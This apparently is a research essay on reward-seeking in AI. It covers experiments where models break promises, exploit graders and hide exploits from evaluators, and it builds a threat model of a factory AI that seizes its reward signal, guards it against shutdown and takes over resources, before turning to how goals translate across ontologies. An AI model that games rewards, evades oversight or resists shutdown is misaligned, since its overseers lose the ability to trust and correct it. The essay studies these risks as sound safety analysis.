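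In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set taught it that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after the first set and 9 per cent after the second. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The checkpoints differed similarly in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

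This is much better evidence for step 1 than a record of cheating, because a belief about reward changes what the model does. The effect also appears without fake documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, in which a model came to follow hints about reward over direct instructions as its capabilities training progressed.

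Højmark and colleagues collect signs of the same tendency in other frontier models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. During an evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests it would face. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another OpenAI evaluation had taken a strong interest in how their scorer worked.

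A model can think about graders without wanting their approval. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study models that reason about tests and oversight instead of engaging only with the situation in front of them. Such a model can disregard what the grader rewards, or misjudge it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test about refusing dangerous instructions but concludes that the test rewards obedience.

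Another explanation involves no new goal. According to *demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking*, models learn about reward models and safety tests from text before reinforcement learning, which then amplifies reasoning about them because that reasoning happens to produce high-scoring outputs. The o3 results are compatible with this, since a habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it would also make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader. The distinction matters for step 2 because a model with this habit may have no reason to take over the grader, whereas a model that wants a high score for its own sake would.

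The results also don't settle whether a model wants approval as an end or as a means. A model that pleased graders to avoid retraining would be protecting some other goal, and step 1 would be false of it. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the same team say that current models probably seek approval without ulterior motives, but that all their results fit both explanations. They also caution that training on fake documents might change a model in unintended ways, and they did not broadly compare the altered models with the originals on unrelated tasks.

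Researchers have at least shown that they can deliberately train a model to have a general aim of this kind. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how they taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about biases in reward models, the systems that stand in for human raters during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours favoured by these biases had nothing in common except that the model knew reward models rate them highly. Anthropic later reproduced the result in Llama 3.3 70B.

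### What the models might take reward to be

A model that aims at reward still has to represent it as something. In a forum comment, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, who worked on the o3 study, lists some possibilities: what the grader wants, what will update the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or what number a particular memory location holds. Meinke doesn't claim to know which of these a given model uses. The experiments on coding style can't distinguish between them, because if the grader scores list comprehensions highly, a model guided by any of the three would write them.

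If nothing updates its weights after release, a model that cares about those updates has nothing left to pursue. If a model instead cares about approval, that approval is undefined when no grader is present, as Højmark and colleagues point out. Meinke suggests that such a model might still behave perfectly well by asking what a good reward model would reward if there were one. It would then be reinterpreting its goal, much as step 6 describes, but because its grader is missing, not because its picture of the world has changed.

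Models could also differ in how much reward they care about, and whose. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen distinguishes an AI that wants reward over a whole episode from one that wants the highest return on each action. The two usually behave alike, but he thinks the second might be less likely to attempt a takeover. Meinke points to an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on tests sabotaged research against such cheating. He takes this as mild evidence that the model wanted future copies of itself to get reward easily, and so cared about more than its own current score. Current models may not have any of these goals in a pure form. Mallen writes in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that their misalignment is "still somewhat incoherent", although he sees it moving towards a concern with doing well in training and evaluations.

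None of these systems has undergone an ontological revolution. The fake documents changed what the o3 checkpoints believed about graders' preferences but left their concept of a grader intact. The method depends on this, because it works only if the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. The results make step 1 more plausible for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, mainly on coding tasks, but they are no evidence for or against steps 4 to 7. To test those steps, researchers would have to split the concept of a grader, for example by teaching a model that approval, weight updates and stored scores no longer occur together, and then observe which of them the model pursues.

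## Would an agent with maximal reward go on investigating the world?

Once the factory AI holds its score at 1, no discovery can raise the score. Discoveries may still be useful to the AI, depending on whether it only learns from past rewards or also plans for future ones.

### Learning from a constant reward

Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate V of the reward they can expect from now on and correct it after every step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k steps away has only γ^k of its full weight. The present estimate should equal the reward r that arrives plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The learner therefore adjusts V in proportion to the error

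δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Take γ = 0.999. While the AI earns an honest 0.7 a minute, V settles at 0.7/(1 − 0.999) = 700. In the first minute after it seizes the line, the error is 1 + 0.999 × 700 − 700 = 0.3, and V starts to climb. If each correction moves V by a tenth of the error, most of the climb takes about a week. V settles at 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000, where the error is

1 + γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ) = 0.

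From then on, reward gives the learner nothing to correct. It doesn't guide a policy-gradient learner either. When every action earns 1, the learner's updates average out to zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Individual updates can still make the agent's habits drift, but the drift doesn't tend to improve its physics or anything else.

If the line fails and the reward drops to 0, the error becomes −1 and learning resumes. By then the learner has lost its signal, and if the owners have switched the learner off, it cannot learn from the loss.

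Other parts of the system may go on learning. A model that predicts camera images has its own prediction errors, whatever the score line reads. Some designers also give an agent a curiosity bonus for observations it failed to predict. This bonus could keep the agent busy without leading it to physics. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching a source of noise, because it stays unpredictable. In the paper's view, this is a problem for all rewards based on information, and changing the agent probably can't solve it. An agent with a curiosity bonus is also no longer a pure case of step 1, since it pursues something besides the score.

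### What a planner can still lose

A planner can still have reason to act when its learning error is zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) points out that a trained agent keeps acting to obtain the rewards it anticipates, even if none arrive after training. A planner that has seized control of its reward signal can foresee ways of losing it. It needs electricity and spare parts, and it needs people not to switch it off. Bengio and his co-authors think securing all this could require controlling much of society's economic infrastructure.

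Simple arithmetic shows what such security is worth. Let h be the probability, at each step, that the agent loses the signal for good. It receives 1 now, and with probability 1 − h it is in the same position at the next step. Its value is therefore V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

Cutting h from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the value from about 500 to about 909 when γ = 0.999, but only from 1.9980 to 1.9998, a gain of 0.09 per cent, when γ = 0.5.

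These values also determine how much risk the agent should accept to gain knowledge. Suppose an experiment would reveal how to make h ten times smaller but might immediately destroy the signal. The agent should run it if the chance of destroying the signal is below the figure in the table.

| Cut in h | Value with γ = 0.999 | Acceptable risk with γ = 0.999 | Acceptable risk with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
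| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 500 to 909 | 45% | 0.09% |
| 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 909 to 990 | 8% | 0.009% |
| 0.00001 to 0.000001 | 990 to 999 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |

For small h, the value is close to 1/((1 − γ) + h). Reducing h further therefore raises the value a lot while h is large compared with 1 − γ, the agent's rate of impatience, but very little once h is far below it.

The agent's patience also has to match the length of its research. If a step lasts one minute, an agent with γ = 0.999 gives half weight to a reward eleven and a half hours away and practically none to a reward next month. It would improve the lock on the server room but would not start a ten-year programme in particle physics. 1 − γ has to be about one in ten million for a reward ten years away to keep more than half its weight. A superintelligent agent might do ten years of human research in far less time and so need less patience,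 but step 3 still requires it to care about a future at least as long as its investigations.

### How a limited goal can use unlimited resources

Bostrom argues that modest goals don't guarantee modest behaviour. This matters for an agent that wants only a 1 on one line, which might seem a modest goal. In his example, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can, after making them, keep testing whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specification, and acquire more resources for further tests. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent maximises expected utility, and no other action would increase it more. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, gives a version with ten paperclips.

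The factory AI differs in that it does not need to check that its present score is 1, because its goal is about the number it receives, and it has already received a 1. Its remaining uncertainty is about the future. If it wanted a 1 only for the next hour, it would have nothing left to do after that hour, but an agent that wants a 1 every minute for as long as possible always has future scores to protect.

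Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small region of space. It would still have reason to gather resources from far outside that region, to build stronger defences around it and computers to work out how to use it better. The score line is a region of this kind. Once the score is at its maximum, the agent has no competing use for energy or matter, so even a tiny gain in security can justify using them. Bostrom adds that this would take few resources to start if the agent could build self-reproducing space probes, since it would have to launch only one that worked.

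Bostrom argues that discounting need not end this expansion. Resources gained in the distant future are worth almost nothing today, but the resources used to launch a probe at that time are too, so launching it can still be worthwhile. This argument works when the agent uses and gains resources at about the same time, but not for research that uses many resources now and brings benefits centuries later.

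An agent with no impatience, which maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, has the strongest reason to lower h. If h stays at any fixed level above zero, the agent will eventually lose the signal and its long-run average will be zero, so it has to keep lowering h. If h starts at 0.001 and halves every thousand steps, the agent has about a 13.5 per cent chance of keeping the signal for ever. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. It only speculates that they would also tend to seek nearly all available resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reward-learning agent would outcompete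 people for energy and leave none for growing food.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom can agree with the second point, since the agent in his argument acquires resources to achieve a goal that somebody gave it, not out of an urge to dominate. Pinker's objection is stronger against the assumption that anyone would build an agent that maximises so single-mindedly.

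### Clamping the reward or replacing every input

The factory AI can fix only its reward signal at 1, so that its percept becomes (o, 1), where o is the real camera input. Or it can replace the whole percept with a fabricated one, (o*, 1), where o* might be a picture of a well-run factory.

The choice determines whether new evidence can reach the agent. Suppose the agent thinks its present physics is 99 times as probable as a rival theory, and it runs an experiment whose result is ten times as likely under the rival theory. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1. Two more such results would make the rival about ten times as probable as the old theory. But if the agent has written its own observations, they are equally likely whichever theory is true of the outside world, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many experimental results it writes.

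An agent whose utility is the reward signal has no reason to give itself a false picture of the world. Doing so would not raise a reward that is already at its maximum of 1, and it would hide dangers such as a fire in the server room. Ring and Orseau note that their reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information from the world after it has used the delusion box. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose that information when they overwrite their observations. The prediction seeker would live longer if it knew about the dangers around it, but taking in real information leads to prediction errors, which lower its utility.

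Even an agent that intends to blind itself may investigate first. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then switch on the box. Any evidence for a new physics would have to reach it before then, but it could still reanalyse stored observations afterwards and might find a better theory.

### Leaving research to a subsystem

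Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. The factory AI could build a research system and consult it. One model for such a system is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose as a tool for people. It has a world model, which produces theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. By design it has no lasting goals. The factory AI could ask such a system, "If I replace the power supply, how likely is the line to read 1 in a year?"

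A research system with goals of its own would be more dangerous to its builder. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that any agent that is part of its world must either reason without creating intelligent subsystems or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its own goals. A badly contained research system could become the greatest threat to the score line.

Delegation might seem to protect the AI from an ontological crisis, since the research system would adopt the new physics while the AI kept its old concepts of lines and minutes. But the AI's questions are in the old vocabulary. To answer the question about the power supply, the research system has to decide which arrangements in the new physics count as the line reading 1. It needs a translation map. If more than one map fits the old usage, the AI's plans depend on whichever map the research system uses, although nobody has altered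 a word of the AI's goal. Delegation therefore moves the problem of step 5 to the point where the two systems exchange questions and answers. (This conclusion is an inference. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor *Embedded Agency* discusses a saturated agent that delegates its physics.)

The agent could instead delegate only the risky experiments. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95 per cent, then picks the plan with the best worst-case value among them. Such an agent avoids novelty, so a mentor sometimes acts on its behalf. The agent still sees the results and updates its own models, so its beliefs would change if the mentor's experiments favoured a new physics.

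In the same design, saturation could end even delegated exploration. Cohen and Hutter scale values so that the maximum is 1. The agent calls on the mentor when the mentor's estimated value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, which in one version is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. An agent whose worst-case value had reached 0.99 would therefore have a chance of at most 1 in 200 of calling on the mentor at each step. Such an agent would still be unlikely to seize its own reward line. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a suitable setting, it will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

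### When inquiry stops

A strict planning horizon can end inquiry completely. An agent that counts only the next five steps places no value on research whose benefit comes at the sixth. The browser-based agent that planned six moves ahead, rewrote its sensors and then did nothing useful is an example. Under steep discounting, such as γ = 0.5, more safety always has some value, so the agent would still do research that used no resources and carried no risk. But real experiments use resources and carry risk, and this agent will refuse nearly all of them.

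A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough. If the factory AI needed an expected value of 400, it could stop when h was 0.001, since its value would already be 500. If it needed 900, it would have to investigate until h fell to about 0.00011. The threshold doesn't oblige the agent to stop, though, because a plan to turn the continent into defences also meets it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argues that intelligent machines will satisfice as people do, since optimising over everything they know would take too much computation. Another answers that someone who writes a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function to maximise.

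An agent may also stop because investigation is dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped because, among other reasons, it is unsure whether it will itself remain stable. If the factory AI had to rewrite part of its own code to work with a new physics, it might lose the signal through a fault in the new code. The table shows that with γ = 0.999 and h at 0.001, it should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent for a tenfold gain in safety. With h at 0.00001, even a 1 per cent risk is too high for the same gain, and it does better to leave its design unchanged. Bostrom compares this to the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

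An agent can also stop investigating too early out of caution. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its code intact, in a world that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent chooses a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never chooses that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would never find out. It gathers knowledge because knowledge helps it survive, but only when it expects to be able to do so safely.

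Most of these limits could also keep an agent from taking over the score line. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) discusses short-sightedness and risk aversion as ways to prevent this, but raises concerns about both. An agent that seized its signal through a long and risky plan has already shown much of the patience that step 3 requires, while one that stumbled on a shortcut during training has shown none and may well stop there.

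### Does security require a new ontology?

A patient planner with working cameras thus has reason to keep investigating, but most of what it needs to know concerns things that already fit into its ontology, such as power stations, spare parts and owners with access to the off switch. It can learn a great deal about these without changing any of its basic categories.

Some dangers do require new categories. In 1978 two engineers at Intel, Timothy May and Murray Woods, traced random errors in memory chips to alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in the packaging. An engineer from 1890 could have counted the errors but could not have explained them without the concept of radioactive decay. Yet the discovery only added a kind of particle to the engineers' picture of a chip. Manufacturers used purer materials and better shielding, and no one had to reconsider what it meant for a memory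 cell to store a 1.

An agent has a stronger reason to question its basic physics if the dangers it knows about don't explain all its failures. Suppose the factory AI builds many copies of its score line as a test. Known dangers should make one copy in 100,000 fail per step, but one in 10,000 does, so nine-tenths of the failures are unexplained. With γ = 0.999, eliminating these unexplained failures would raise the AI's value from about 909 to about 990, which is enough to justify a long search. The search might reveal another impurity in the packaging or a wholly different physics, and the agent can't tell in advance which.

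Bostrom expects that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena, but he doesn't claim that it would need a new ontology to protect a reward signal. That further claim is an inference from the value of security, and it holds only if some important danger can't be understood in the old terms. Even then, the agent could make better predictions without restating its goal. It could use the new physics to calculate when the line will fail and still define its goal in volts and minutes, as long as those terms refer to something definite.

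## What happens to a goal when the ontology it is written in is replaced?

In de Blanc's temperature example, an agent that models matter as classical atoms adopts quantum physics, and a physicist who knows both theories can restate its goal by hand. But programmers can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand, and a learning agent may adopt an ontology they don't understand. De Blanc therefore looks for a procedure that would restate the goal automatically. Keeping the agent in its first ontology permanently would avoid the problem but limit the agent's power.

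### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's procedure works on finite state models, which have a limited number of states that the agent doesn't see directly. At each step the agent takes an action x, and a table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from the current state to each possible next state. The agent then receives an observation, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in the new state. De Blanc assumes that the possible actions and observations belong to the agent's body and stay the same when its model changes.

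Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one, and let U assign a utility to each state of O₀. A translation map φ assigns each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The translated utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the expected utility under that distribution. For example, if φ assigns a new state a probability of 0.7 on an old state with utility 10 and 0.3 on one with utility 0, the new state has utility 7.

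How the goal carries over then depends on φ, which maps the states of one model to those of the other. De Blanc wants the models' structure to determine φ, regardless of how their states are named. φ should match each state with its counterpart if the models have the same structure, and come close if their structures are nearly the same. He expects successive models to be similar because they describe the same reality.

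To find such a map, he looks at how well each model can simulate the other. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Suppose the agent wants to know what action x does in some state of O₁. It can look this up in O₁, or it can take a detour by translating the state into O₀, predicting the effect of x there, and translating the result back. With good maps the two answers nearly agree:

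φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ.

The models should also agree about what the agent will observe, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. De Blanc wants the same to hold when O₁ simulates O₀.

He measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability for the outcome divided by Q's. It is zero when P and Q are identical and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. If a model's own prediction is 50–50 and the detour gives 90–10, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. The procedure adds up these divergences over all states and actions and chooses the two maps that make the total as small as possible:

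Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The observation terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, which would make the tables the wrong size.)

### A corridor with an extra position

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five positions.

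De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them little by little until it could find no further improvement. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

| New position | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility function gives 1 to old position 4 and 0 to the rest, so the translated one gives 1 to new position 5 and 0 to the rest. The agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc considers this the most natural answer, though he allows that one could argue for stopping a step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

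The goal survives largely because the agent can see the right end. If φ matched new position 5 entirely with old position 3, the old model would give zero probability to what the agent sees there, and the divergence would be infinite. No such observation fixes the translation of the middle. In the new model, a step right from the middle always leads to position 4. If the agent translates the middle into the old model first, it becomes old position 2 or 3, and the step leads to old position 3 or 4. Translating back then gives new position 4 a probability of only 0.36 and new position 5 a probability of 0.50. Even without a step, translating the middle into the old model and back returns the middle only 28 per cent of the time.

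A goal that depended on the middle of the corridor would carry over less well. Suppose the programmers had wanted the agent to stand in old position 3. The same map would give new position 4 a utility of 1 and new position 3, the middle, about 0.5. Old position 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the longer corridor those descriptions fit positions 3 and 4 respectively. The procedure gives the higher utility to the position next to the end, which may not be what the programmers meant.

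Even when the best outcome stays the same, the agent's attitude to risk can change. Suppose the four old positions had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the five new ones get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The agent would now give up a guaranteed place at position 4, worth 2, for a 70 per cent chance of position 5 and a 30 per cent chance of position 1, worth 2.1 on average. If the new utilities were evenly spaced instead, position 4 would be worth 2.25 and the agent would refuse the gamble. The old utility function doesn't determine which spacing is right, because it covered only four positions.

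### Where the translation runs out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and intends it as a starting point. It covers only finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. The search also found several local optima, maps that no small change could improve although better ones existed. An agent whose search stopped at one of these might end up with a different goal from an agent that searched longer. De Blanc leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, models that divide time into steps of different lengths, and models with continuous states. The move from classical to quantum physics involves continuous models, so the method doesn't cover his own temperature example.

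Readers raised other doubts in a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought the search for specific algorithms was doomed or at least highly premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. Measuring 90–10 against 50–50 gives about 0.53 bits, while the reverse gives about 0.74. This asymmetry does less harm than it might seem to, since swapping the old and new models, along with the two maps, leaves the total the same. The choice of divergence is still open to doubt, because a different measure would weigh the same errors differently and could select a different map, and so a different goal.

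The agent's new goal also depends on its range of actions. The agent from 1790 had to keep as much caloric as possible in a tank. If it could mostly just mix hot and cold water, energy would behave most like caloric, because mixing conserves energy but increases entropy. If it could mostly just run nearly ideal steam engines, entropy would be the better match. De Blanc's total gives every action equal weight, so the new goal would depend on which experiments the designers had equipped the agent to perform.

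Some goals have no counterpart in the new ontology. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated several problems as one. A model can become more or less detailed, as when physicists replaced atoms with smaller particles. The context of a goal can change while the level of detail stays the same. Or the goal can prove to be unfounded, as when someone orders a system to find a sister who doesn't exist. De Blanc's corridor is an example of a change in detail. His method cannot detect a case like the nonexistent sister, because φ must match every new state with some mixture of old ones. It would always produce an answer, even if the old goal referred to nothing.

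A successful new theory usually explains why the old one worked as well as it did, and this explanation supplies much of the translation between them, but only for situations in which the old theory worked. Special relativity, for example, yields Newton's results at low speeds. Suppose an agent has to keep a lamp lit for as many hours as possible, and the lamp has fuel for 1,000 hours. According to relativity, if the lamp flew at 87 per cent of the speed of light, it would burn for 1,000 hours by a clock travelling with it and about 2,000 by a clock on the ground. The agent has a reason to launch the lamp if it counts hours by the ground clock, but not if it counts them by the lamp's clock.

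The two agents behave the same at everyday speeds, so no observation made at those speeds can show which of them has translated the goal as its designers wanted. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* raises the possibility that a change in an AI's ontology goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. In the lamp example, the difference would appear only once the agent could build a very fast rocket.

### Diamonds made of unknown stuff

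The lamp's goal contains an ambiguous word, "hour", but a goal with an apparently exact definition can also fail. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital that Pärnpuu attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a diamond maximiser, an agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To isolate the problem, the page assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, a processor outside the physical world, and no rival agents.

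Two kinds of ignorance can still cause problems. First, the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom as one with six protons, and a proton as a combination of quarks, but quarks might have parts too. Second, they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

AIXI has the second difficulty in an extreme form because it treats the programs that predict its percepts as black boxes. A program might predict every image from a webcam and contain an accurate model of each atom in front of it, but there is no general rule for extracting a diamond count from an arbitrary program. Without such a rule, a diamond-maximising version of AIXI has no utility function to calculate, even if its physics never changes.

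The obvious remedy is to limit the agent to hypotheses that the programmers can read. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei might allow only models in which the world consists of classical atoms, and represent carbon as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function would count type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Yudkowsky's page calls this agent AIXI-atomic. It would work as intended in a universe of classical atoms.

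In our universe, AIXI-atomic eventually sees the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum effects. An agent with common sense would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would update its utility function to count those. This step is called utility rebinding, and according to the page, no candidate formula for it is known. AIXI-atomic can't take the step because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Instead it looks for the simplest classical world that would produce the same observations. That world contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows.

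AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world that contains the computer. A diamond in a jeweller's window is only part of the simulation, so it doesn't count. It's unclear how the agent would behave, but it would have no direct reason to make what its programmers call diamonds.

Allowing AIXI-atomic to believe in nuclei would not help if its utility function still counted only classical atoms. Suppose it gave every nuclear or quantum world the same utility c, and let ε be the small probability it still assigned to worlds of classical atoms. If its actions don't affect ε, the expected utility of an action a is

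(1 − ε)c + ε × (expected diamond after a, in a world of classical atoms).

The first part is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choices. Even if ε were one in a billion, the agent would act entirely for the sake of worlds it considered almost impossible. An agent that can't believe in our universe behaves the same way as one that doesn't care what happens in it.

Rebinding would also require settling questions that the original definition never had to. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons and is radioactive, with half of any quantity turning into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that had never heard of neutrons could not have a view on whether carbon-14 belongs in a diamond. The page compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many of the parts of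 a human mind but not all of them. Knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain doesn't settle the question, because part of it is about what to value.

An agent may face such problems long before it finds new physics. A realistic agent would think about an aeroplane's wings when it worked on aerodynamics and its atoms when it worked on chemistry, rather than model the whole aeroplane atom by atom. According to Arbital's page, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it learned anything new about what they are made of. If its utility function depended on the old representation, the goal would need rebinding even though the agent's beliefs about matter had not changed. So for goals about the outside world, the argument needs something weaker than step 4, because a change in how the agent represents familiar things can be enough.

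### An agent that never leaves its ontology

AIXI-atomic does not go through an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because its goal remains well defined. A commenter in an early online discussion of such crises turned this into a general objection. If designers write an agent's prior (its initial probabilities for different hypotheses) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, because new evidence only shifts probability among hypotheses it already had. If those hypotheses are rich enough, the agent models its strange observations in terms of the old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does. Otherwise it grows more and more confused. In both cases the utility function still applies, though perhaps not to what the designers had in mind.

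A variant of the corridor shows what confusion might look like. Suppose all the agent's models have four positions, and one step in a hundred slips and leaves the agent where it was. Walking from the left end to the right should take three steps, but it always takes four. Under the agent's models, a four-step crossing has a probability of about 3 per cent, so ten in a row would be extremely unlikely. But none of the models has a fifth position. If the agent could adjust the rate of slipping, it would conclude that about one step in four slips. Either way, it would still know what the right end was and would still go there.

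For agents like these, the objection defeats step 5, because the terms of the goal keep their meaning and the agent has nothing to reinterpret. But this offers designers little reassurance. The programmers of AIXI-atomic wanted diamonds and got an agent concerned with the world outside an imaginary computer. They could not rely on the goal they had written because it stayed fixed while their own understanding of carbon changed.

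The objection doesn't apply to agents that replace one model with another, as de Blanc's do, because they still need to translate their goals into the new model. It also doesn't apply to an agent with a broad prior and a narrow utility function. For example, a diamond-maximising AIXI could consider any computable physics, but its goal would have meaning only in programs where it could recognise diamonds.

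Designers could let the agent predict with any model but evaluate outcomes only in its original concepts. It would still need a map from its best model to those concepts, so the translation problem would return every time the model changed. For practical use, de Blanc suggests doing the translation in advance. Programmers would write a utility function for one model and use a procedure to extend it to a whole family of models before they switched the agent on. As long as the truth lay within that family, the agent would never face a crisis, and the objection would apply to it as well. The risk would then be a faulty translation made before the start, or a discovery that no model in the family could express.

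It is less clear how this problem applies to systems that learn their concepts from data, since nobody writes down their prior or their utility function in an explicit ontology. The commenter thought it unlikely that designers would ever specify both by hand. To the commenter, the important question was how well an agent's values extend to all kinds of unfamiliar situations, and an agent that had handled earlier ones well would very probably handle a new physics too. A comment below Arbital's page argues similarly that an agent that learned what the word "programmer" means under the old physics could use the same method again under the new one, and that its beliefs about what the word refers to might simply adjust along with its other beliefs. The same commenter suspects that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts people to write out a model of the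 world by hand.

This reply is strongest for typical cases. An agent that had learned about diamonds from thousands of labelled stones could probably identify them after it learned about nuclei, because it could still check against those stones. The reply is weaker for cases the examples do not settle. Natural diamonds contain hardly any carbon-14, so labelled stones would not teach the agent whether a diamond made entirely of carbon-14 should count. An agent that could make one would need another source for the answer.

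Pärnpuu goes further and argues that the problem is largely independent of how engineers build an agent. He includes even "open-ended" systems, which are free to choose and change their own goals and which nobody intends to keep any particular goal. He argues that these systems still need a reliable link from goal to action to result if they are to act coherently when their models change. That is a reason to think that every such agent needs some way to connect its goals with its current model, but not that the connection will preserve the goal the agent had before.

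## Does a goal defined as reward escape the problem?

A new ontology can leave a diamond maximiser's goal undefined, but de Blanc says AIXI avoids this problem because its goal is about its own percepts. If de Blanc is right, step 5 of the argument is false for any agent that pursues reward.

### The case for immunity

At each step AIXI receives one percept from a fixed, finite list. For the factory AI, a percept might be one of the images its camera can produce, together with one of 101 scores from 0.00 to 1.00. Every program that AIXI considers, whatever physics it contains, predicts percepts from this list. AIXI values a plan at

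V = Σ w_ν V_ν,

where w_ν is the weight of program ν and V_ν is the total future reward the agent can expect from the plan if ν is correct. Evidence for a new physics moves weight from some programs to others. It doesn't affect V_ν, because the scores are already there in the program's output and AIXI only has to add them up.

Suppose the factory AI is choosing between two power supplies for its score line. A program based on classical physics predicts a total score of 500,000 over the next year with supply X and 480,000 with supply Y. A program based on quantum physics predicts 450,000 with X and 490,000 with Y. If the AI gives the classical program a weight of 0.99 and the quantum one 0.01, X is worth 499,500 and Y 480,100. If experiments reverse the weights, X is worth 450,500 and Y 489,900. The AI then switches to Y without needing a translation map, because both programs predict scores.

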